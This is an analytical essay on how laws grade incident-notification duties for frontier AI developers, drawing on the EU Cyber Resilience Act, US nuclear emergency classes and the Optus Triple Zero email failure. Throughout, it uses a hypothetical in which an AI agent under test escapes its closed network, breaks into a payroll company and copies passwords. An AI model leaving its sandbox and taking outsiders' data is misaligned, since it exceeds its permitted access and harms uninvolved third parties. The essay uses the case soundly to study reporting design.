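# Tiered incident-notification duties for frontier AI developers

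## What an incident-notification duty consists of

An incident-notification duty is a legal obligation to tell particular people, within a set time, that something has gone wrong. Aviation, health care and finance have long had such duties. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States now impose them on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A tiered duty grades incidents by severity and requires developers to report worse ones sooner and to different people.

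Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, a model that can run programs and use a network without a person approving each step. The test asks the agent to break into a dummy server on a closed network. The network is misconfigured, so the agent reaches the open internet, breaks into the server of a small payroll company and copies a file of passwords. The payroll company needs to know because its server is still vulnerable and the passwords still work. Its clients may have to warn their own staff. The national team that handles computer emergencies will want to know whether other companies run the same faulty software. A regulator has to decide whether the developer may continue testing, and other developers who rent the same test network may have the same wrong setting. The developer probably doesn't know whom to contact at the payroll company, which it had never heard of before the incident.

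### The parts of a duty

A law covering such a case has to settle six matters. One is the trigger, the fact that makes an incident reportable, such as a death, a stolen model or an intrusion. Lawmakers can base the trigger on actual or potential harm. If the trigger is financial loss, the payroll break-in becomes reportable only when somebody uses the passwords.

The deadline can run from the incident itself, its discovery, the point at which the developer reasonably believes it happened, or its confirmation. Two laws that both allow 24 hours can therefore have due dates a week apart if they count from different events. The recipient may be a regulator, an emergency service, an affected party, another government or the public. The channel is how the notice is sent, such as a web form or a staffed telephone line. A pre-assigned contact list of named roles and working numbers helps keep a notice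 sent on time from sitting unread in a mailbox over the weekend.

The content requirement sets what information the notice must include. Requiring more detail can delay the notice, because a developer that must explain the cause of an incident cannot do so on the first day. The penalty applies when a developer fails to notify or notifies late, and it must outweigh the reputational damage and lawsuits that a notice can bring.

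Laws can grade these duties by the severity of the incident, by reporting stage, or by both. Under severity tiers, a law might allow one day to report an agent that disrupts a power grid and two weeks to report one that leaks a harmless file, and it might send the two notices to different offices. The European Union's AI rules, for example, set different deadlines for different kinds of serious harm. Reporting stages set successive deadlines for a single incident, such as a short warning within a day, a fuller account within three days and a final report within a month. Readers easily confuse the two because both produce a list of deadlines. If "72 hours" in a statute is the deadline for a severity tier, the authority may have heard nothing before then, but if it is the deadline for the fuller account, the authority should already have a first warning.

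### Stages in the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software sold in Europe, requires manufacturers to report in stages. Most of the law applies from December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on the market. Manufacturers must report severe incidents affecting a product's security and actively exploited vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that reliable evidence shows an attacker has already used.

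| Report | Severe incident | Actively exploited vulnerability | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Countries where the product is available, as far as known; for an incident, whether the manufacturer suspects an unlawful or malicious act |
| Notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | General nature of the event, steps taken so far, steps users can take; for an incident, an initial assessment |
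| Final report | Within one month of submitting the notification | Within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available | Full description with severity and impact; the likely root cause of an incident, or details of the fix for a vulnerability |

The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines run from the same moment, and both are upper limits, because the text also requires each report "without undue delay". A manufacturer need not resend information it has already supplied. The final report on a vulnerability has no due date until a fix or workaround exists.

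The Act sets a single threshold for severity. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it has put, or could put, malicious code into the product or a user's network. All severe incidents have the same deadlines, regardless of how many users they affect. Reporting less serious incidents and near misses is voluntary. *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, recommends considering a voluntary report when it is unclear how to classify an event.

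The deadline starts when the manufacturer "becomes aware." According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026), another law firm's note, the official guidance puts awareness at the point where an initial assessment gives the manufacturer a reasonable degree of certainty. Some of the checking therefore happens before the deadline starts.

Manufacturers file notices through a single online platform run by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Each notice is addressed to one national computer security incident response team, and ENISA normally sees it at the same time. The team must be the one in the country where the manufacturer mostly takes its cybersecurity decisions. A manufacturer with no such base in the Union uses the country of its authorised representative or, failing that, of its main importer, then of its main distributor,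 and finally the country with most of its users. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October 2026, warn that a notice addressed to the wrong team may be invalid and have to be resubmitted. If the platform is down, the manufacturer should wait for it to come back. In urgent cases, the manufacturer may contact the national team directly but must still file afterwards.

The platform also has smaller defects that affect deadlines. Its 72-hour counter currently runs for 48 hours from the early warning, so if a manufacturer sends its warning at hour 6, the platform marks the notification overdue at hour 54, eighteen hours too soon. ENISA plans to correct this. The platform does not yet accept voluntary reports, so manufacturers cannot use it to follow the law firm's advice on doubtful cases. Each manufacturer names one primary representative and up to twenty others, who can see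 and continue one another's submitted notices but not their drafts. ENISA advises companies to register only when they have something to report, to spare the national teams the work of checking them. This is reasonable for the teams, but it means that many manufacturers will first see the registration form in the middle of an incident. However, registering takes only minutes for someone who already has a login, and an unverified representative can file straight away.

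After receiving the notice, the national team must pass it on without delay to its counterparts wherever the product is available, unless security grounds justify holding it back. Under the European Union's text, the manufacturer must also inform affected users, and all users where appropriate, but the law sets no deadline in hours for this. If the manufacturer is slow, the national team may inform users itself. After consulting the manufacturer, it may also inform the public or order the manufacturer to do so. The manufacturer does not have to notify outsiders like the payroll company, which never used the developer's product.

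Fines for breaking the reporting rules can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies pay no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline. The Act also provides that sending a notice does not in itself increase the sender's liability, so that companies have one less reason not to report.

How far these duties apply to AI models is less certain. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the official guidance treats an app the user installs as a covered product, but not software that runs remotely and that the user only accesses. A chatbot used only through a web browser would therefore seem not to be covered. A downloaded app that depends on a model on the developer's servers is harder to classify, because the Act's definition of a product includes remote processing that the product needs to work.

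### Reporting, sharing, response and disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes three activities in its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The brief describes information sharing as a continuing exchange in all directions, usually voluntary and dependent on trust. The Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 that covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Incident reporting starts with a defined event and runs one way, from the company to an authority, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is the work of containing and repairing the damage in real time.

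The Frontier Model Forum's brief concludes from this distinction that companies will share less if joining an information-sharing forum exposes them to new reporting obligations. It adds that a mandate to report does not give the authority the staff to act on the reports. Broad definitions bring in so many reports that the serious ones are hard to find, so the Frontier Model Forum would leave near misses and minor anomalies to voluntary channels. It also warns that a deadline too short for root-cause analysis leads to unreliable reports.

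These arguments all favour a lighter duty, and they come from the companies that would have to report. The point about root causes is sound, but it is an argument against a single early deadline for a full report. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the cause of an incident only in the final report, and the first day's warning can be a few lines long. The case for leaving out near misses is weaker for AI than for most products, because an agent that leaves its test network has shown the same fault whether it finds a password file or nothing worth taking.

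The brief compares the three activities, listing regulators and oversight bodies as the actors in reporting and mentioning affected parties only under response. A lawmaker who followed it closely would set a deadline for notifying the regulator but leave the notification of affected parties to the developer's own response plan.

Public disclosure, which the brief does not discuss, is another separate act, in which the developer publishes an account that anyone can read. It reaches victims whom the developer cannot identify, but it also reaches attackers. A developer that published the payroll break-in before the company had fixed the vulnerability would be showing them a way in. A confidential notice to the company carries much less of that risk, so the two can reasonably have different deadlines.

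### What each recipient can do with a notice

The idea of sending different information to different recipients predates current AI laws. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers report to governments, to one another and to independent experts. They noted that existing AI incident databases recorded tangible harm from deployed systems but omitted near misses and anticipated risks, and they included both in their own categories. Developers would give details of how they build their models only to governments, but would share accounts of incidents, dangerous capabilities and safeguards with all three groups.

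A government that receives a report can order further tests of a model or change its rules. Other developers can look for the same weakness in their own models and revise their emergency plans. Independent experts in fields such as biology can tell officials what a finding means and what else to ask for. To discourage free riders, Kolt and colleagues would let a developer receive reports only if it also contributed them. An incident report would describe the hazardous use but omit the model's architecture and training data to protect trade secrets, and competitors might receive it without the developer's name.

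The proposal also listed what a government office needs before it is worth reporting to: secure systems, technical competence, independence, and the legal power and resources to act. An office that receives notices but cannot order any action adds a reporting step without protecting anyone. The proposal left two questions about timing for later work: whether deadlines should follow the calendar or a risk threshold, and whether governments should be notified sooner than other developers.

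Its recipients do not include victims, though in the payroll case the victim company needs the news most urgently. The company can close the security hole, cancel the passwords and search its logs for anyone else who came in the same way. Nobody else can do these things as quickly, and to begin, the company needs to know only which server the agent entered, when, and what the agent took. A regulator deciding whether to halt the developer's tests needs a much longer account and can usually wait a little for it.

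### Where the time goes

The time between an incident and the moment when somebody can act on the news is a sum of four parts:

total delay = time to detect + time to verify and decide + time to deliver + time for the recipient to pass it on

The payroll break-in serves again as an example, with invented numbers. The developer's staff notice the agent's activity after ten days, or 240 hours. They spend 20 hours confirming what happened and deciding to report it. Finding the right office and getting the notice through takes another 4 hours. The office then takes 48 hours to trace the payroll company and reach somebody there who understands the message.

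240 + 20 + 4 + 48 = 312 hours, or 13 days

If the law allows 24 hours from discovery, this developer has complied, because its 20 hours and 4 hours add up to exactly 24. The payroll company has still had an open vulnerability for thirteen days, or 312 hours. Cutting the deadline to 12 hours would reduce that total to 300 hours, or by about 4 per cent. If the developer called the company itself in the same 4 hours, that would remove the last delay and save 48 hours. Detecting the intrusion after one day instead of ten would save 216 hours.

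The developer can regain some hours if the deadline starts later. Suppose it needs the first 12 of the 20 hours of checking to reach reasonable certainty, the European guidance's standard for starting the deadline. The deadline then runs from hour 252 to hour 276, so the developer could deliver its notice 12 hours later than in the example and still be on time.

Lawmakers could count the deadline from the incident itself, so that it includes the time taken to detect the incident. The developer in the example would then have been in breach nine days before it knew of the incident. Such a rule would reward good monitoring, but it would also punish a company for reporting an intrusion late when careful monitoring could have missed it, and it would give a company that discovers an old incident a reason to keep quiet. A duty to monitor tests and keep usable logs would address the 240-hour detection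 delay more directly.

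## Emergency classes at American nuclear power plants

Nuclear power plants in the United States have one of the oldest and most detailed tiered notification duties. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, wrote most of the rules after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. When something goes seriously wrong, the plant's operator declares one of four emergency classes. The class determines which extra staff come in and what the surrounding counties prepare to do. The time limits for the first calls are the same for all four classes, and only events short of an emergency have longer ones.

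Section 50.72 of the NRC's regulations, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, sets the deadline for calling the agency. It appears in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules. *Appendix E to Part 50*, reproduced on the private website CustomsMobile, sets the requirements for emergency plans, including calls to state and local authorities. A working plan is a condition of the operating licence. Under the licensing rule in the eCFR, the NRC relies on the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to review the state and local plans.

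### The four classes

Appendix E names the classes and refers to joint guidance from the two agencies for detail. The current edition of that guidance is NRC's *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (2019), better known as NUREG-0654. The last column of the table shows how a scheme from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, grades the loss of the electricity a plant needs to cool its fuel.

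| Class | Condition of the plant | Expected radioactive release | Loss of power that puts a plant in this class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may have declined, or there is a security threat | None that calls for action outside the plant | No power from the outside grid for 15 minutes |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or may do so | Small, far below the dose at which officials would protect the public | Only one source of power left for 15 minutes |
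| Site area emergency | Systems that protect the public have failed or probably will | Not above that dose beyond the site boundary | No outside or on-site alternating current for 15 minutes |
| General emergency | Severe core damage has occurred or is imminent, and the containment building may fail | Possibly above that dose beyond the site | The same total loss, lasting longer than the plant can cope with |

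A plant's operator can declare a general emergency before any radioactive material has left the site. A county that waited for a measured release before evacuating might have to move people through the radioactive plume.

### Action levels written in advance

Each class has a list of emergency action levels, which are conditions that put the plant in that class. Under Appendix E, the levels must use readings from instruments inside the plant, such as the pressure in the containment building and the response of the emergency cooling system, as well as readings from radiation monitors. The operator agrees on the first set with state and local governments, and the NRC approves it. The operator reviews the levels with those governments every year.

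The industry scheme simplifies many decisions by counting barriers. Three barriers contain the radioactive fuel: the metal cladding around it, the sealed cooling circuit and the containment building. Losing the cladding or the circuit, or coming close to it, is classed as an alert. Losing or nearly losing any two barriers is a site area emergency. If two are lost and the third has failed or may fail, the plant is in a general emergency. Each barrier has its own list of readings, so the person in charge can compare the gauges with a chart. The scheme also allows that person to declare an emergency on judgement alone, for conditions that nobody foresaw.

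A 2015 draft of the NRC's guidance, *NUREG-0654/FEMA-REP-1, Rev.2*, has the shift manager approve the action level until someone more senior takes over. It allows 60 to 90 minutes after an alert for extra staff to arrive, so the people already in the building have to make the first classification, at any hour.

### From the control room to the county

Suppose instruments show at 02:00 that the cooling circuit has a leak the operators cannot stop. The event and its times are invented, but the limits come from the regulations.

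Appendix E requires the operator to be able to classify an emergency within 15 minutes of the readings becoming available to the control room, so the shift manager has until 02:15. The chart shows one lost barrier, and the shift manager declares an alert at 02:09. The operator must be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of the declaration, so it has until 02:24. At 02:14 a member of the shift calls the county and reads out the plant's name, the emergency class, the time of the declaration and whether any radioactive material is escaping. The county dispatcher authenticates the message by a method agreed beforehand and wakes the county's emergency manager at 02:18. Nobody has to evacuate yet, but the county can call in staff.

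Section 50.72 requires the plant to call the NRC immediately after it calls the state or local agencies, and no later than one hour after the declaration, which in this case is 03:09. For an alert or any higher class, the plant must also, within the same hour, switch on a data link that sends its readings directly to the NRC.

At 02:40 radiation readings show that the cladding has failed as well. Two barriers are now gone, so the plant is in a site area emergency. The shift manager has until 02:55 to declare it, and the plant must notify the county within 15 minutes of the declaration. If the containment building also came under threat, state and local officials, not the operator, would have to decide whether to sound the sirens. In the most urgent cases, the system should allow them to alert people within about ten miles of the plant about 15 minutes after the operator's call.

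15 minutes to classify + 15 to notify + 15 to alert the public = 45 minutes

Each step after detection has its own time limit, but in the payroll example no deadline covered the 48 hours the office took to reach the victim.

The NRC (2011) set a time limit for classifying an emergency in November 2011, long after the limit for the notification call. Until then, the regulation's 15 minutes began only when the emergency was declared, so the time a shift manager spent deciding on the class did not count. Appendix E now also states that the time for classifying is not a grace period in which to repair the plant and avoid declaring. Time that reactor staff spend doubting a gauge counts toward the limit, which is stricter than Europe's Cyber Resilience Act, where a manufacturer can check until it is reasonably certain before the deadline starts.

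A report made on this timetable will often be incomplete, so section 50.72 requires updates during the event. The operator must immediately report any worsening of plant conditions, any change of class, the results of its assessments, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood".

### Slower reports for lesser events

Section 50.72 also covers events that fall short of an emergency, and these deadlines generally run from the event. The operator has one hour to tell the NRC that it departed from its technical specifications, the operating limits in its licence, as the rules permit in an emergency. It has four hours to report a shutdown that those specifications require, or an unplanned trip of the protection system while the reactor is running. It also has four hours to report any safety-related event about which it plans a press release or tells another government agency.

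Operators have eight hours to report less urgent matters. These include a fault that could have stopped a system from removing heat from the reactor, even if the system wasn't needed at the time, and the transport of a contaminated person to hospital. Operators must also report non-emergency events like these that staff discover later, provided they happened within the past three years.

The NRC developed these grades through experience. According to its *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*, the original rule of February 1980 listed twelve types of significant event and gave operators one hour to report each of them. Amendments in 1983, 1992 and 2000 separated emergencies from other events, dropped several categories and created the four-hour and eight-hour groups.

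The same analysis, an undated draft, supports removing six more reporting requirements. In 2018 a petitioner had asked the NRC to abolish all non-emergency notifications. The NRC's staff proposed to drop only reports that have little importance for safety, need no prompt action or duplicate other records. They estimated an average net benefit of about $3.7 million, with some costs to local governments that rely on the notices. As of July 2026, section 50.72 still contained the requirements. The proposal lends some support to the view that minor reports can become a burden, but the NRC staff made it after the agency had received such reports for four decades. A new AI regulator would have no such record to help it distinguish useless reports from early signs of a more serious problem.

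### Lines, names and tests

The NRC's notice to operators, *Immediate Reporting of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors* (1980), made a dedicated telephone line to the agency's operations centre the primary channel for reports, with an ordinary commercial line as the fallback. A duty officer answers the dedicated line 24 hours a day. Section 50.72 keeps this arrangement and accepts any other method that gets the report through if both lines fail.

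Appendix E requires the emergency plan to identify state and local officials by title and agency. The plan must also list the titles and alternates of those in charge at both ends of each communication line, along with a backup means of communication. Each communications system needs a backup power source. The operator tests its lines to nearby state and local governments and to the NRC's headquarters and regional office every month. It tests links to other federal emergency organisations and to field teams every year, and the data link normally every quarter.

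Phone numbers in emergency procedures can go out of date when staff change jobs, even if the job titles beside them remain correct. The 1980 edition of NUREG-0654 therefore asked every organisation to update the numbers at least once a quarter, and to provide round-the-clock staffing for the communication links that start a response. Without such checks, a disused address can go undetected until someone sends a notice to it, as happened in an emergency-call outage at the Australian telephone company Optus. A plant must also report the loss of a major part of its communications system to the NRC within eight hours.

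Every two years the operator and the local authorities rehearse the whole plan. Over an eight-year cycle the scenarios must include one with little or no release and one that starts at, or quickly reaches, one of the two highest classes. This keeps staff from expecting the same scenario each time. If the NRC and FEMA cannot conclude from an exercise that the plan would work, the operator has to hold another.

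### Three Mile Island and the rules that followed

The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began at about 4:00 on the morning of 28 March 1979, when a valve stuck open and the reactor started losing cooling water. According to the presidential commission that investigated it, the operator declared a site emergency shortly before 7:00 and reached the state's emergency agency within minutes. The operator's call to the regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) went to an answering service, which rang two officials at home, but both had already left for work. The NRC learned of the accident when the office opened at 7:45, by which time the plant was in a general emergency.

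The telephone arrangements caused about 50 minutes of this delay, and nearly three hours passed before anyone declared an emergency. The duty officer and the dedicated line addressed the telephone delay. To shorten the longer delay, staff needed action levels they could use to determine what a set of readings meant.

The NRC proposed new emergency-planning rules in September and December 1979 and held workshops with state and local officials, operators and the public in January 1980. The rules took effect that November. In December 1979, FEMA took over the lead federal role for preparedness outside the plants (Federal Register, 1998). It has since reviewed state and local plans and evaluated the exercises held every two years.

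The NRC now wants to loosen parts of this system. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, a July 2026 proposal would let every type of reactor use performance-based emergency planning, which sets required results and gives operators more choice in how to achieve them. It would also allow more flexibility over public alert systems and changes to emergency plans. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

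### Ortega's comparison with AI

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) uses the reporting rules for nuclear power, aviation and dual-use biology (research that could also help someone cause harm) as templates for a reporting duty on frontier AI. Ortega argues that accidents or attacks in each of these fields could kill thousands of people within months, expects AI systems to pose comparable threats soon, and calls all four fields "security-critical".

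The number of possible deaths is a good reason to require notification, but the deadline should depend on how soon people need to act. The 15-minute limits make sense at a reactor because people nearby need time to take shelter or leave. For a stolen password, the deadline should be short enough that the notice arrives before somebody uses it.

Ortega's argument about the design of the duty is more persuasive. The older rules list reportable events precisely and include events that hurt nobody but could precede an accident. In 2024, for example, a nuclear operator in Connecticut reported that a secondary containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor core would melt.

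To bring the same precision to AI, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, a structured argument, supported by test results, that the model does not pose risks such as a large-scale cyberattack. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case. The developer would have to tell a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. It might call a telephone line staffed day and night or send a form to an address monitored at all hours, and both sides would have designated contacts. The agency could coordinate containment, investigate the cause with access to the model, and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

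Ortega illustrates this with a hypothetical attack in which someone uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid operator. The developer had claimed in its case that its safeguards would withstand attempts to bypass them. The attack weakens that claim, so the developer phones the agency six hours after discovering the attack, and the agency warns the grid operator.

Like an action level, the national security case settles in advance much of what developers must report. But developers may disagree about whether an event weakens a claim, whereas shift managers reading the same gauge should reach the same answer. Ortega leaves the standard of evidence to later research and accepts that some judgments would remain difficult. Developers would also have a reason to claim as little as possible. As one remedy, the paper suggests that the agency insist on broad claims,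 such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

Broad claims would catch more incidents, but they would also be vague. Ortega criticises a definition by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development for similar vagueness, because a developer's staff may not know whether an event "could plausibly" lead to serious harm. Staff would have much the same trouble deciding whether an event weakens a claim about unacceptable risk.

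The proposal also has no severity tiers. Its single 24-hour limit resembles the NRC's first rule of 1980, which set one deadline for a dozen kinds of event. The proposal names only the agency as a recipient, so the grid operator in Ortega's example has to wait for the agency to pass the warning on. A reactor operator, by contrast, calls the state and county before the federal regulator.

The comparison is weakest on detection. A reactor has fixed instruments, failure modes that engineers have studied for decades, and neighbours who live within a known distance. An AI agent can break into a company on another continent, and the first sign may turn up in that company's logs months later. Ortega leaves open how developers would discover incidents and how actively they should look. The proposal covers only models that the public can already use, so the payroll break-in, which happened during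 a test, could fall outside the duty. Ortega notes, however, that developers could in principle write national security cases for internal use too.

Pre-written action levels could still work where AI development produces clear readings. A developer that tests agents on a closed network can log every connection. It could agree with a regulator that any connection to an outside address belongs in the lowest tier, a login to an outsider's system in the next, and copying data or disrupting a service in the highest. Night-shift staff could apply these rules without calling a specialist. The contact list would be harder to prepare. A nuclear operator knows in advance every county it may have to call, but a developer can store numbers only for the regulator and the national computer emergency team, and must find the victim's number after the break-in.

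## Outdated contacts in the Optus emergency-call outage

In September 2025 a failed network upgrade at Optus, Australia's second-largest telephone company, stopped hundreds of people from reaching Triple Zero, the national emergency number. Optus emailed the federal communications department that afternoon, but to an outdated address for outage notices. Department staff found the emails the next day, after the telecommunications regulator phoned about the outage.

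The Australian Senate's *Proof Committee Hansard* (2025) gives the fullest account of the notices. It is the uncorrected transcript of a hearing on 8 October at which senators questioned department officials. The Senate also published the emails.

### The outage and the emails

The upgrade began after midnight on Thursday 18 September. An independent review that Optus commissioned from Kerry Schott found at least ten mistakes. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that Optus gave its contractor Nokia incorrect instructions, and that Nokia chose a method that shut down key equipment without redirecting calls. The fault affected South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. It lasted almost 14 hours, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), an engineer's reading of the review.

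Of 605 emergency calls in that time, 455 failed, according to the news agency AAP. Optus and Nokia took 13 hours to understand the problem. Five people had told an Optus call centre that their emergency calls weren't working, but the centre did not pass the warnings on. Early alerts also reached a network operations centre, where staff attributed them to the upgrade.

At 2:45 pm a government affairs manager at Optus emailed the department to say that some customers in two states were having trouble with Triple Zero calls (Optus, 2025). Seven minutes later the same manager wrote that services were back to normal and that "10 calls may have been impacted", but more than 450 calls had failed.

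| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 18 September, after midnight | The upgrade starts to block emergency calls |
| Thursday, 2:45 pm | Optus emails the department's old address, with a copy to the minister's office |
| Thursday, 2:52 pm | Optus emails again: fault fixed, perhaps 10 calls affected |
| Friday 19 September, 3:30 pm | The regulator telephones the department: about 600 missed calls and three possible deaths |
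| Friday, about 4:00 pm | Optus telephones the department |
| Friday, about 4:30 pm | The minister learns of the major outage |
| Monday 22 September, 11:09 am | The department asks Optus to use the new address |

The department therefore learned of the outage 24 hours and 45 minutes after the first email. The BBC's *Telecoms company sent emails to wrong addresses during deadly outage* and Muzaffar (2025), in *Australia’s telecom company sent outage alerts to wrong emails*, reported that the emails lay unread for more than a day. Officials confirmed this for the department's mailbox, but the minister's office had received copies on the Thursday. The officials at the hearing could not say who had read those copies or whether anyone had followed up.

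Other recipients also heard late. According to Critical Comms' *Optus under investigation following Triple Zero failure*, a carrier must notify Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls, of a significant outage as soon as possible. The carrier must also inform the department, the industry ombudsman, the national emergency agency and the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA). Officials told the Australian Senate that the duty also covered state emergency services, and that state governments had publicly complained that Optus never told them how serious the outage was.

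### What the late notice could have changed

Estimates of the number of deaths have changed. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that early accounts linked the outage to four deaths. Officials told the Senate there were three, and Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026) gives two. None of these accounts attributes a death to the misdirected emails.

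Senator Nita Green, who represented the minister at the hearing, said that a correct address would not have changed the outcome, because the outage was over by the time Optus wrote. That is true of the blocked calls, but people who had failed to get an ambulance might still have needed one that afternoon. The Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero Custodian* (2026) describes a procedure in which a carrier tries to contact each caller whose emergency call failed, and refers those it cannot reach to the emergency services. Police may then visit in person. A carrier that knows of only ten failed calls can check on only those ten callers or refer them to the emergency services.

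In July 2026 ACMA took Optus's mobile subsidiary to the Federal Court, alleging 1,005 breaches of the duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls (ACMA, 2026). At a maximum of A$250,000 each, the penalties could exceed A$251 million. The allegations are unproven and concern the failed calls, not the emails. Optus companies had already paid more than A$12 million over an outage in November 2023.

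### Why the emails failed

The department had set up a separate mailbox for outage notices because new reporting rules from 1 July had greatly increased their number. According to The New Daily (2025), the address changed only seven days before the outage, although the department had warned companies weeks earlier. iTnews' *Optus used wrong email address to inform gov of Triple Zero outage* reports that Optus confirmed on 12 September that it had updated its systems, and that it sent 272 notices to the new address.

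An Optus government affairs manager sent the two emails on 18 September. When the department corrected the address four days later, the manager replied, "I will add this email to our database." Optus thus seems to have kept at least two contact lists and updated only the one used for routine notices. During its most serious outage of the period, an employee writing emails manually used the other list.

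The department had also kept the old mailbox open for weather and hazard alerts, so an email sent there did not bounce. Staff checked it at least every two days, but only the new mailbox had a roster. Officials could not tell the Australian Senate whether the old one forwarded messages. James Chisholm, a deputy secretary of the department, told senators, "I would not consider notification complete if it's sent to the wrong place." ENISA takes a similar view of notices under Europe's Cyber Resilience Act. A legal rule to that effect gives senders a reason to check their contact lists, but it does not get a misdirected warning to anyone. The department could have arranged for the old mailbox to forward outage notices for a few months at almost no cost.

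Optus did not ask for an acknowledgement in either email, so the manager could not tell an unread message from one the department had read and found unremarkable. If Optus had expected a reply within 15 minutes, it would have had reason to phone at 3:00 pm.

ChannelNews' *Optus Repeats Email Blunder in Triple Zero Outage Alert* reports that Optus emailed Telstra at 3:17 pm that day but misspelt the address. Optus discovered the error when it called Telstra, and forwarded the email correctly at 3:26 pm, so the call limited the delay to nine minutes. Optus first called the department about a day later.

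The low figure probably did more damage than the old address. The department receives tens of outage notices a day and does not pass every one to the minister. One official told the senators that the Optus emails looked like the many others. He later said that staff act on every notice that mentions Triple Zero, so it is hard to know what they would have done if the emails had gone to the right address. The best available evidence is that copies reached a working address in the minister's office on Thursday, yet the minister did not hear of the major outage until Friday.

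Optus could have avoided false reassurance by writing that it had found ten failed calls so far and was still counting. Neither email gave a start time, and a reader who knew that the fault had lasted since the early hours might have doubted that only ten calls had failed. The manager promised an update if more information came in, but the department heard nothing further until Friday afternoon. By the time staff found the emails, the figure of ten was out of date, and Optus was telling the regulator that about 600 calls had failed.

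### The American rule for 911 outages

In November 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) addressed several of these faults by adopting common notification requirements for companies that originate or route calls to 911, the US emergency number. As soon as possible, and no later than 30 minutes after discovering an outage, a company had to notify every 911 call centre the outage might affect. It had to do so by both telephone and written electronic message, unless the centre had agreed to something else. It then had to send any further important information within two hours of the first contact.

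The FCC also required companies to keep contact details for each call centre and to review them at least once a year. It may have amended these terms since 2022.

The requirement to use two channels would have helped most in the Optus case, because a call to the department at 3:15 pm on Thursday would have exposed the wrong address, as the call to Telstra did. The two-hour limit for a follow-up would have made less difference, because Optus sent its follow-up after only seven minutes and the information in it was wrong. A better rule would require further updates until the company has finished counting those affected.

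An annual review would also have been too slow to catch an address that changed a week before the outage. American nuclear plants test their main emergency lines every month, but even a monthly test could have missed the change. A change of address needs its own test on the day it takes effect.

The 30-minute deadline also starts when a company discovers the outage, and Optus had warnings hours before it understood them. Whether a company's notice is on time could depend on whether discovery means receiving complaints from five customers or finding the cause. An AI developer would face the same question if an outsider reported strange traffic from its network and the first employee to read the message dismissed it.

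### Australia's changes after the outage

Tougher Australian rules took effect on 1 November 2025, six months after they were published. Carriers must now share information on the scale, cause and location of an outage in real time with emergency services, as well as with the regulator and the department. Officials said the carriers needed the six months to change their systems.

A new law also gave formal powers to the Triple Zero Custodian, which oversees the whole emergency-call system from within the Department of Infrastructure. In *Triple Zero service outage* (2025), the department reported an exercise with 130 participants on 20 October and promised to look for gaps in the notification rules. In November, at the Custodian's request, ACMA ordered Optus to supply its notification procedures.

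The Department of Infrastructure says that by February 2026 the Custodian had given mobile carriers separate instructions for reporting events that affect Triple Zero, as distinct from ordinary network faults. Staff now log each notice and escalate it based on the incident's scale and nature. This should make a Triple Zero failure easier to spot among dozens of routine notices. But if staff judge the scale from the carrier's own figures, another report of ten failed calls could still get a low priority.

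### What a working contact list needs

An AI developer can draw up its list before any incident, at least for the authorities it would have to notify. Each entry should start with a role, because people change jobs. When Optus sent its emails, Chisholm was acting as head of the department and another official was doing Chisholm's job, so a list of names alone would have directed a caller to the wrong person. The entry should also include the current name, which helps a caller get past a switchboard, and a deputy for nights, holidays and unanswered calls.

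The entry also needs two channels that are unlikely to fail together. A telephone call gets someone's attention, and a written message gives that person an accurate record to pass on. Two mailboxes in the same office are a poor pair, because a network fault or an empty office can leave both unread.

The recipient should acknowledge the notice within a set number of minutes, and the entry should tell the sender whom to call if no acknowledgement comes. An automatic reply should not count as acknowledgement, since it can come from a mailbox nobody monitors.

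Every entry in the contact list should show the date of its last check and the result of its last test message. The people who would send a real notice should send the test, using the tools they would use at night or on a weekend. A test of Optus's routine system would have succeeded, as 272 ordinary notices did, but it would not have checked the government affairs manager's list. It is safer for the whole company to use one list, with one person responsible for changes.

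The following entry is an illustration, and all its details are invented.

| Field | Model entry |
|---|---|
| Recipient | National computer emergency team |
| When to notify | An agent logs in to an outside system without permission |
| Role and current holder | Head of incident intake, A. Example |
| Deputy | Duty officer, available at all hours |
| First channel | Staffed telephone line, with the number also kept on paper |
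| Second channel | Monitored incident mailbox, within 10 minutes of the call |
| Acknowledgement | A person confirms receipt and gives a case number within 15 minutes |
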